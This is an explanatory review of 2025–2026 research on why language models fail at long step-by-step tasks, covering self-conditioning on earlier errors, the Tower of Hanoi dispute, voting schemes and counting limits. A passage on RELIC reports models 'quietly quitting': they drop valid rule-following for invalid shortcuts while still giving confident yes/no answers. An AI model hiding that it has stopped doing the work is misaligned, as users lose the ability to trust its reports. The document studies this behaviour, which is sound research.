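*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in long tasks, an error at one step is more likely if there was an error at the previous step. This pattern alone doesn't show that one error causes the next. For example, a stretch of unusually hard additions could also produce several errors in a row.

Sinha and colleagues removed this ambiguity by replacing the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format. They chose what share of the totals in this history would be wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so a long conversation reduces accuracy even without errors. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Because the conversations were equally long, the errors must have caused this additional loss, which is the self-conditioning effect.

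The researchers suspect that earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes because models are trained to predict likely text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. The experiment establishes the effect but does not test this explanation. Larger models coped better with long conversations, but errors in the history harmed their performance at least as much as that of smaller models. Large models from 2025 that answered without thinking were also affected.

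The scoring could exaggerate the effect, because step accuracy ignores earlier mistakes, so a model that noticed one and restored the true total would be marked wrong for that step. This probably didn't happen often, because the model would have had to add up 100 values silently, and the same models failed when a single message contained just two words.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) supports the main result with a different task. It varies the correctness and the length of a model's earlier output separately and finds that each affects later accuracy. The correctness of the whole earlier output had about twice the effect of the correctness of its last ten items, so older mistakes also affect accuracy.

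If errors in the history do harm, removing the history should help. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns, it kept the sum correct for longer. Older turns can be dropped because the last total contains everything the model needs from them. But dropping them both shortens the text and removes errors, so the experiment cannot show which change helped. *LEAD* (2026) compares shortening the context with isolating each step of a task, and finds that isolation improves reliability more.

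Asking models to check their earlier work helped less. Gemma models did better at first but filled their context windows sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Wrong totals and wrong updates

Self-conditioning makes later updates less accurate, whereas an error that is only carried forward makes only the totals wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how much these effects can differ. In its 400-step ledger, the model receives one record at a time, numbers it, adds two integers and reports whether the record's code has appeared before.

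Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, numbered 8,000 records without an error. Serval then edited one of its replies to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding 1 correctly from the wrong number, so the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Its step accuracy was unaffected, but its task accuracy was zero. One planted error in such an easy count is a weak test for self-conditioning, but it shows that a model can preserve a mistake without making new ones. When Serval stated the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step.

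The count could also fail without an earlier mistake causing it. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the model lost count in all 20 runs, although its work on the records hardly changed. The blocks made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, so total length is an unlikely cause. The model may have lost count because the text separated the last count from the place where it had to write the next one, but Serval does not establish the mechanism.

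In a later experiment over 200 steps, 15 of 20 runs lost count when the model received irrelevant text. None did when the true count followed the text each time. When neutral words of the same length replaced this reminder, 19 runs lost count. In 15 runs, the model received a single reminder after its first error. Four of these recovered and stayed correct, while five never returned to the true count. Serval's program supplied the reminders, and a real system would need its own reliable source for them.

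### Changing the rule as well as the length

In the running sum, the rule stays equally simple at every length. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses finite-state machines to make the rule itself adjustable. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and action. For example, the action "red" might lead from the state "cat" to the state "desk". The prompt contains the whole table, each message names an action, and the model replies with the new state.

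Two of the machines had 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% on the machine with 40 states but about 50% on the machine with 2 states. Qwen3-235B also did better with 40 states.

This result shows that the harm from extra steps depends heavily on the rule. Fifty steps did not hurt Gemini's performance on one machine but hurt it greatly on the other. Both machines had the same number of rules, so the result does not directly compare the effects of step count and rule complexity.

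Gemini's score of about 50% is hard to interpret because the paper describes task accuracy in two ways. If every earlier state also had to be correct, Gemini completed about half of its runs perfectly. If only the current state counted, random guessing between two states would also score 50%.

Samiei and colleagues think that the model struggles to find the right rule among 40 similar ones for the current state. But this makes the two-state machine harder only if the model searches by state first, since each action appears in only two rules with 2 states, just as each state appears in only two rules with 40 states. The model may also lose its place because the two-state conversation repeats the same two words so often, as models do when they copy repetitive strings. Changing the order in which the prompt lists the rules would help to test the first explanation.

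*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures in which each step combines two earlier results. It varied the number of steps separately from how far back those results could be. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Letting steps use results from up to seven steps back, instead of mainly the latest one, lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points on average. The models included Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, fell by more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures.

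These declines have more than one cause. Longer procedures can contain harder arithmetic as well as more of it. Some multiply and divide repeatedly, which can produce very large or very small numbers, and Panda and colleagues deliberately kept cases that divide by zero. Many failures were missing answers or traces that stopped early rather than wrong calculations.

### Writing down intermediate results

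Samiei and colleagues also put two actions into each message instead of one. Accuracy fell sharply with thinking disabled but largely recovered with thinking enabled, which let the model write down the intermediate state first.

Sinha and colleagues found the same thing when they put several words into one message of the running-sum test. Models that answered directly, including DeepSeek V3 with about 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add even two words' values to the total. V3's thinking counterpart, R1, managed more than 100 words. Since a transformer could in principle add a list in parallel, they repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. Models that answered directly again failed at two matrices, while those that used thinking again handled much longer sequences.

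The best models of 2025 could do far more in one reply. The revised version of the paper puts GPT-5's limit at over 2,100 steps, up from over 1,000 in the first version. Claude 4 Sonnet's limit stayed at 432. Because of cost, Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 sequences per frontier model. With 20 sequences, a score at the 80% threshold would typically vary by about 9 percentage points by chance, so the exact limits are uncertain. The gap between the two models is still too large to be explained by chance.

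These results cover models only up to 2025. In Lee's tests, several models from 2026 followed 1,000 room swaps by thinking, which suggests that written steps still help. However, thinking barely helps models count repeated symbols, so the benefit does not extend to every simple rule.

Thinking also protected Qwen3 models against planted errors. With thinking enabled, their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whatever share of the totals in their history was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues write in the paper's text that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning, but they use "mitigates" in their ICLR 2026 abstract. "Mitigates" fits the evidence better because the experiment covered only one family of models.

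Reinforcement learning may explain this protection, if it taught the thinking models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their earlier thinking from the conversation, which may have protected them by letting them approach each turn afresh. Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, still suffered from self-conditioning when their history contained flawed reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore not enough by itself, but the comparison does not show whether the training or the deletion protects the thinking models.

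Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can also hurt its performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The model had to make 196 simple tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. It often succeeded when its earlier reasoning stayed in the context, but its success rate collapsed when that reasoning was removed. Moving the same words into the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Since the words were identical, their place in the conversation must matter, perhaps because the model had learned to expect its reasoning in a particular format.

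Pai and Xian report that the model got the right fingerprint in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced a fingerprint, so 20% of all logged runs succeeded. Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers stopped early, so the true success rate probably lies between the two figures.

They also replaced the tools with a second copy of the model and took a majority vote of three answers for each calculation. The vote removed most of the arithmetic slips. But when the first copy passed on a wrong number, the run still failed, even with every calculation corrected. Voting on single operations can make the arithmetic reliable without helping a model keep track of its state.

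Unfamiliar formats complicate the evidence from L0-Bench too. Sun and colleagues made thinking models skip their thinking by writing the start of each answer for them. QwQ-32B's score fell from 87% to 23%, while Qwen2.5 32B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 50%. Part of QwQ's loss therefore probably came from forcing it to answer in a way it was not trained to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a fairer comparison because it offers both modes. It scored 95% with thinking and 86% without.

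That gap is small compared with the collapse in the running sum because a program trace already contains the value of each variable after every change. Even a model that answers directly therefore writes out its intermediate results. Thinking lets a model check and correct the trace before submitting it, but it is slow. A thinking model with 32 billion parameters took 29 minutes to complete the shortest group of traces, while an ordinary model of the same size took about three minutes on the same hardware.

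### Errors outside the conversation

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. From written descriptions of the failures, they estimated that 20% on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on the third resembled self-conditioning, for example because an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They accept that such judgments are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because its surroundings have not changed. This cannot happen in a running sum, where the conversation contains everything that needs correcting.

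In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how editing an agent's history affects its later work when the error remains in its environment. They paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, edited the record of the agents' actions but left the wrong value in the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, the models filled in 66% of the next entries correctly, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. When the record instead showed the agent entering the right value in the first place, they filled in 44% correctly, compared with 50% with the original record.

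The two edits differed in several ways, such as whether the right value appeared in a user's message or in the agent's own action, so comparing them does not isolate a single cause. A second experiment, in a set of simulated everyday apps, changed the record and the surroundings independently. When a database change had not taken place, the success rate was 45% after a message that it had failed and 28% after a message that it had succeeded. When the change had taken place, the rates were 38% and 49%, respectively. An error-free history improves the next step of a running sum, but an agent with a falsely clean history may leave the original error in place.

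## The dispute over Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

The best-known dispute about failures on long procedures began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They reported that models trained to think before answering solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones, and suggested that these models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics soon blamed the failures on the tests, and the Apple researchers responded in a revised version of the paper in November 2025.

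### What Apple tested

The study used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
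- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

Models had to write out every move, and a program then carried them out in order. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a legal solution counted even if it was longer than necessary. Shojaee and colleagues compared two thinking models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with counterparts that answer directly. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

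On the smallest puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. In one published transcript, Claude solved the two-disk puzzle in three moves and then repeated the solution six times before answering. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest, accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

The models did more thinking as the puzzles grew, then less near the size where accuracy reached zero, although they were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

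Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it, which surprised them because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. The Tower of Hanoi procedure was a short recursive program, which calls itself on smaller stacks, so the model had to keep track of unfinished calls. The Checker Jumping procedure was a search that tries every possible move and backs up after a dead end. A model that follows it still has to do the searching, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about execution alone.

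### Disks, moves and choices

To move n disks, a player has to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the minimum number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves for one to four disks and 2ⁿ − 1 in general. Ten disks therefore require 1,023 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

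Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves required, so a graph of accuracy against disks looks steeper than one against moves. With a constant error rate of 0.5% per move, accuracy would be 73% at six disks, 28% at eight and less than 1% at ten. A sharp fall between six and ten disks therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's ability suddenly breaks down.

The work needed to solve the other puzzles grows with size at different rates, so puzzles of the same size can take different amounts of work. The table shows roughly where the thinking models' accuracy collapsed.

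| Puzzle | Size n | Fewest moves | Size at collapse | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 | 24 |
| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to n | 3 | 11 |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n | 30 | not given |

The number of moves also doesn't measure how hard each move is to choose. Anyone who knows the procedure for Tower of Hanoi can work out every move without searching, whereas River Crossing offers several legal crossings at most points, many of which don't lead to a solution. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possible solutions to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but a model that knows the Hanoi procedure doesn't need to search. The researchers also advise against comparing difficulty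 between puzzles, and they suspect that models have seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles on the web. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with their claim that the puzzles avoid contamination.

A constant error rate does not fit all of their results either. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves in a ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but failed within 50 moves when there were 12 disks. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, because the ten smallest disks have to reach the third peg before the eleventh can move to the second. Since the first 1,023 moves are the same, the two extra disks should make little difference to a model that is following the procedure, but something about the larger puzzle made Claude fail earlier.

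### The comment that went viral

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment dated 10 June 2025, contains many of the objections. Its first version listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author. Alex Lawsen later removed the name because the preprint server does not allow AI authors. He credits Claude with most of the writing, and himself with the main idea, the experiments and the discovery of an error in River Crossing.

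Lawsen did not expect readers to take the comment so seriously. He later wrote, in a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), that he had intended it as "obvious satire". The news site The Decoder reported that he called it a joke filled with errors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, used this to dismiss the comment (Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*). But Kellogg points out that the comment also identified real problems. Its origin is a reason to check each objection separately, and other researchers have since tested two of them.

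### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full solution would take about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Apple allowed 64,000, which would be enough for 12 disks but not 13. The models failed well before that, at around eight disks. The first version of Lawsen's comment explained this by assuming that the models wrote out the whole list of moves again after every move, which would have used up the tokens at six or seven disks. Lawsen dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that models do not do this.

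He now argues that models choose to stop early. In someone else's attempt to reproduce the results, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Marking this as a failure to solve the puzzle treats an unfinished answer as a wrong one.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes long before reaching any token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, within the first 100 or so of 1,023. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their reply shows that the token limit did not cause most of the failures, since an answer that is only cut short contains no wrong move. Models might still make more mistakes when they shorten their answers.

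The remaining 12-disk puzzles are still a doubtful test. The prompt tells models to include a complete list of moves whenever they explore a solution while thinking. By Lawsen's estimate, writing the list once while thinking and again in the final answer would take about 82,000 tokens, so a model that followed this instruction could not finish within the 64,000-token limit.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested more directly whether answer length explains the failures. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a fixed number of moves per request, with each new request continuing from the resulting position. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation. Their prompts followed Apple's, which leave the model to find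 the procedure, and starting each request in the middle of a solution may have made that harder.

They also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked worse, and failures began at four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

### Puzzles with no solution

The objection to River Crossing is correct. The puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs if the boat has at least four seats, but a smaller boat with k seats allows at most 2k − 1 pairs. Apple used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs, although the maximum is five. Every model was bound to score zero on these items, even one that correctly recognised them as impossible.

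Shojaee and colleagues removed these items from the revised paper. Their explanation, that the puzzle's structure changes at six pairs and makes it less suitable for testing planning, understates the error. Their stronger point is that most models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, and made their first wrong move as early as the fourth.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved versions with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. This is less impressive than it sounds because there is an easy method. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Nobody leaves their partner, so the safety rule never matters. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they only repeat the same two steps.

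The hardest case was five pairs with a three-seat boat, the most pairs that a boat of that size can get across. Very few sequences of crossings are safe in this case, so the model has to search carefully. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say that puzzles with more pairs and three seats have more solutions, but by their own rule these puzzles have none. Their results still show that a short puzzle can be much harder than a long one.

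Apple's three-pair puzzle is a similar limiting case, since three pairs is the most that its two-seat boat can get across. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with it. The failures that Shojaee and colleagues found there are therefore real, but not every thinking model of 2025 failed this way.

### Grading and random errors

Lawsen also considers a grader that allows no correction. Under such a grader, a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would write a perfect 10,000-token answer only 37% of the time. He regards this calculation as misleading because it assumes that models cannot notice their limits and adapt. Apple's grading let models fix mistakes while thinking and reverse a legal but unhelpful move later in the answer, but they could not correct an illegal move in the final list.

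Shojaee and colleagues answer a related objection, that long answers fail because models pick each token partly at random. They set R1's temperature to zero, so it always chose the most likely token. R1 then failed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it got 18% of eight-disk answers right and failed at nine. Random sampling also helped in Blocks World.

This shows that random choice was not the main cause, but it does not rule out small errors that add up. In Raju and Netrapalli's threshold account, for example, the errors come from the model's calculations and would remain at temperature zero. The evidence is also thin, because Tower of Hanoi has only one standard starting position for each number of disks. A model without randomness should give much the same answer every time, so repeating the test 25 times adds almost no information.

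### Failure to execute or failure to reason

Another way to avoid a long answer is to ask for a program. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. He thinks the models understand the solution and that Apple tested only whether they could type it out.

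Shojaee and colleagues compare this objection to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Shojaee and colleagues add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This weakens Lawsen's evidence, because a model could write a familiar program from memory. But a model could also fully understand the method and still make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

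The two sides partly disagree about what counts as reasoning. Supplying the procedure didn't help the models in Apple's experiment, so the main obstacle was probably executing the procedure rather than finding it. Shojaee and colleagues accept that execution is part of the problem, but they count the reliable execution of logical steps as reasoning. The running-sum experiments, which require no planning, show that models of that period could fail through execution alone, so a failure at move 50 of Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence that a model cannot plan.

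River Crossing supports Apple's interpretation better, because four moves are too few for rare slips to accumulate. In a published transcript of the two-pair version, Claude rejected several legal positions because it wrongly thought they broke the safety rule, then accepted one that did break it and declared the solution perfect. Claude applied the rule correctly in places, but it made its first mistake right after the first crossing it tried, so neither the length of the answer nor the number of steps can explain that mistake.

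### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a team at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and they made no errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking, and called it separately for every move. Each call supplied only the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple procedure:

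- If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk to the next peg in a fixed direction.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it.

In each call, the model returned one move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call. At each step, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were more likely to be wrong.

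The required lead has a large effect. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. If errors are independent, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, close to what Meyerson and colleagues measured for answers of normal length, a single answer would be wrong about once in 1,000 moves. Requiring a lead of two reduces the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%.

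Errors were not completely independent. At step 10,241, the program needed 18 votes, far more than at any other step. In two published wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on the same peg for the top one. Without the discarding rule, the first two votes were both wrong at many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. If a wrong answer were the most likely one at even a single step, more voting would make the system more likely to fail.

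The result shows that a small model can apply the rule very reliably when it sees one position at a time. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so positions in large puzzles are not much harder on their own. This is evidence against the idea that models fail on large puzzles because the individual moves are too difficult. The result also helps explain why splitting the task had not worked for Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who supplied no procedure and did not use voting.

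In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, the surrounding program stored the position, started each step afresh and removed the errors, so the result does not show that GPT-4.1 mini could write a million correct moves by itself. Nor does it show that the model could discover the procedure, since they say they tested execution and not insight. They also assume that someone has already divided the task into small steps with answers that a program can compare, which is often the hard part of real work.

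### Less effort on harder items

The decline in thinking is harder to explain than the errors, since a model that is merely prone to slips should keep working. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks that models recognise they cannot reliably write out thousands of moves and look for a shortcut, which would be good judgment.

When a test asks for a one-word answer, the problems can get harder without the answer getting longer. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a prompt containing a grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols. One rule might let S become A followed by B, and another might let A become the symbol t43. The model must answer yes or no to whether the grammar can produce a given string. A generator creates random grammars with up to about 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

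This test requires a model to search for the right combination of rules, so it doesn't measure rule application alone. But the required work is well understood. Standard methods take time proportional to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight.

As strings got longer, the models' token use rose at first, peaked at roughly 10% of the limit and then fell, even though longer strings require more work. On the largest grammars, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, o3, averaged 70% overall, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63% and o4-mini with 59%.

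Petty and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly relied on invalid shortcuts, such as judging a string by whether it looked too long or lacked a certain symbol. The change came at about the length where token use peaked. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, so Petty and colleagues infer the same change from those models' token use alone. They call the change "quiet quitting" because someone who sees only the answer cannot tell that the model has stopped applying the rules.

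This makes Chan's interpretation less convincing as a general explanation. The task did not require a long answer, and a model with good judgment would have reported that it was guessing. But the prompt discouraged this by requiring every response to end in yes or no. A third option, such as "not determined", would show whether models can identify when they have given up.

The step-by-step Hanoi test supports the same conclusion, but its results need careful interpretation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that total token use dropped once the puzzle reached eight disks, partly because each trial ended at the first mistake. Tokens per request, a better measure of effort, also fell. When two copies of the model worked together, token use stayed high even though they could not solve the puzzle, so the drop depends on the set-up as well as on difficulty.

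Petty and colleagues published the final version of their paper in a journal in July 2026, but they tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. Newer models may not give up as early. In Lee's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept thinking for longer as the number of room swaps grew. These tests need no search, so the results do not show whether newer models still turn to shortcuts on a task like RELIC.

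### Designing a fairer puzzle test

A designer can avoid the River Crossing error by having a program solve every item first. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 8,192 arrangements, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Impossible puzzles can still be useful if the prompt allows "no solution" as an answer and the grader accepts it.

The token limit should leave room for at least one full draft as well as the final answer. The grader should also record whether a failed answer was a refusal, an abbreviation, a cut-off or an illegal move, rather than only giving each a zero. Requiring the model to state the position after each move, as *LEAD* does for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, helps to distinguish a badly chosen move from a correct choice carried out wrongly.

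A test of execution should set difficulty by the number of moves, and its prompt should contain a procedure that determines each one. In a test of planning, the number of choices and the scarcity of solutions matter more than the number of disks or pairs. Starting positions should also vary. Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates from random steps throughout the 20-disk solution, which provides about a million different test items instead of one.

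## Counting repeated symbols, and what happens inside the model

Counting identical symbols requires following a rule but, unlike some puzzles, no planning. In May 2026, Dai and Fan gave 126 model variants a row of symbols such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many there were. The models had to reply with a single whole number and could not use tools. Each symbol adds one to the total, so the number of steps equals the length of the row.

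### How far models can count

Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length at which it stops counting reliably. Their supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, reports capacities from below 32 to 2,176 symbols, measured with an adaptive ladder that allowed an average error of up to 5%. About a quarter of the variants failed at the starting length of 32. At least two of these results are doubtful because they come from models that Dai and Fan later excluded over provider errors.

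In the revised version, Dai and Fan tested 205 models and required exact counts. The median capacity was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. The table compares the two measures for some of the models.

| Model | Up to 5% average error | Exact, thinking off | Exact, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618 | 622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 | 174 |
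| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 113 | 152 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | below 32 | 12 | at least 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 54 | 51 |

Claude Opus 4's lead on the ladder came largely from the tolerance, which at 2,176 symbols allows an average error of more than 100.

Newer models do not always count further. The median limit rose from 44 for models released in 2025 to 56 for those released in 2026, but Anthropic's Opus line fell from about 620 to below 200 between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. The catalogue stops in August 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. A later test, *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), had models count dots in images. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at least 80% accurate up to about 150 dots and undercounted beyond that. Counting dots in images also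 requires perception, so this limit is not directly comparable with the limits for text.

In five repeated runs, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% at 98 symbols to 20% at 107. If the chance of an error were the same for every symbol, accuracy would not fall to 20% until about 700 symbols, so occasional slips cannot explain such a steep drop.

Beyond their limits, models often give round numbers. In the May tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. Other wrong answers get some of the digits right. In one later test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked this model for only the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, on rows of up to 479 symbols. The model reasons before answering, so it may have lost a block of 100 while tallying.

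About 5% of the replies in May (501 of 9,797) were not a single number. Dai and Fan took this as a sign that when a model loses count, it also loses control of its answer format. But 266 of these contained step-by-step counting or an explanation, which breaks the instruction, though it is a sensible way to attempt a long count. Another 141 were blank, and 28 repeated the sequence.

### Nested records and second tasks

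To test whether the limit applied only to identical symbols, Dai and Fan had models count records. A record counted only if its key matched the innermost item in its nested brackets. For example, a record with the key LM and the path (HZ[<LM>]JQ) counts. GPT-5.4 correctly counted 416 matching records, while the other seven models, all from OpenAI, failed at the starting level of 32.

The records differed from one another and even carried serial numbers, so models miscount more than just identical symbols. But the test does not show that the seven models lost count, because misreading the brackets in a few records would also be enough to fail at that level. Scoring each record separately would distinguish these two causes.

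Dai and Fan also had GPT-5.4 mini count symbols while answering a question. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did. Counting a second kind of symbol interfered less. They concluded that counting and complex problem-solving compete for the same limited resource inside the model.

This conclusion weakened when Dai and Fan later ran several combinations five times each on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Following a chain of links between words lowered Claude's counting capacity by a third every time. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini's by about a fifth, not clearly more than a control text of the same length did. Applying a rule to a single row had lowered the two models' capacities by 28% and 36% in single runs, but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated the test.

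### The count inside Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B is an open model from Google, so Dai and Fan could read and change its activations, the numbers that each of its 62 layers computes for each token. The model made its first error at 27 symbols. As the number of symbols grew, it soon settled on 60 as its answer, and later on 100.

Dai and Fan looked for the count in the model's activations using linear probes at four layers, on the last token before the answer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a known quantity. Its weights define a direction in the activations, and the model's position along that direction rose in step with the count, but this pattern disappeared where the model's answers were wrong.

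Dai and Fan concluded that the internal count had collapsed, but they had fitted their probes only to counts the model got right, so the probes' range ended where the model began to fail. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* found that a probe fitted to lists of 3 to 10 items read every list of 11 to 15 items as about 10. Probes fitted to all the lengths but one identified the missing length more than 70% of the time when it was between 11 and 14. The activations therefore still held information about the longer lists that a probe fitted to short lists could not read.

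Another method, teacher forcing, supplies the correct answer token by token and measures how far the model scores each correct token above the alternatives. While Gemma was counting correctly, it scored the right number well above the others. This margin shrank near the failure point and often turned negative beyond it, so the errors did not come from chance in the final choice of token.

Dai and Fan also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. No single feature worked as a running tally. The features that best matched the count rose and fell in different patterns.

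Probes and features show only that something in the model varies with the count. To find out what affects the answer, Dai and Fan used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They started with a row of 10 symbols and inserted activations from rows of 1 to 26 symbols, stretched or compressed to fit 10 positions. Patching the symbols changed the answer strongly around layer 31. Patching just the last token before the answer had an effect only from around layer 51. The model therefore seems to build up the count across the symbols in its middle layers, then move it to the end of the prompt.

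Finally, Dai and Fan tried to restore lost counts by clamping, which sets activations to a chosen value along one direction and leaves everything else unchanged. For rows that Gemma miscounted, they set the last token's activations along the count direction to the value for the correct number. This did not reliably restore the right answer in 40 trials. They inferred that the count involves more than one direction.

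The failed repairs do not show that the count was gone, because changing this kind of direction may have no effect even when a model counts correctly. In the revised paper, Dai and Fan clamped the same kind of direction in six other open models, and the answers almost never changed, even on rows the models counted correctly.

### Evidence from other models

In five of the six models, the reading from a probe in an early layer kept rising beyond the counting limit, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each extra symbol instead of 1. In the last probed layer of all six, the reading fell as the true count rose. No probe gave the exact count reliably beyond the limit. Some information about the size of the count therefore remains, but too little for an exact answer.

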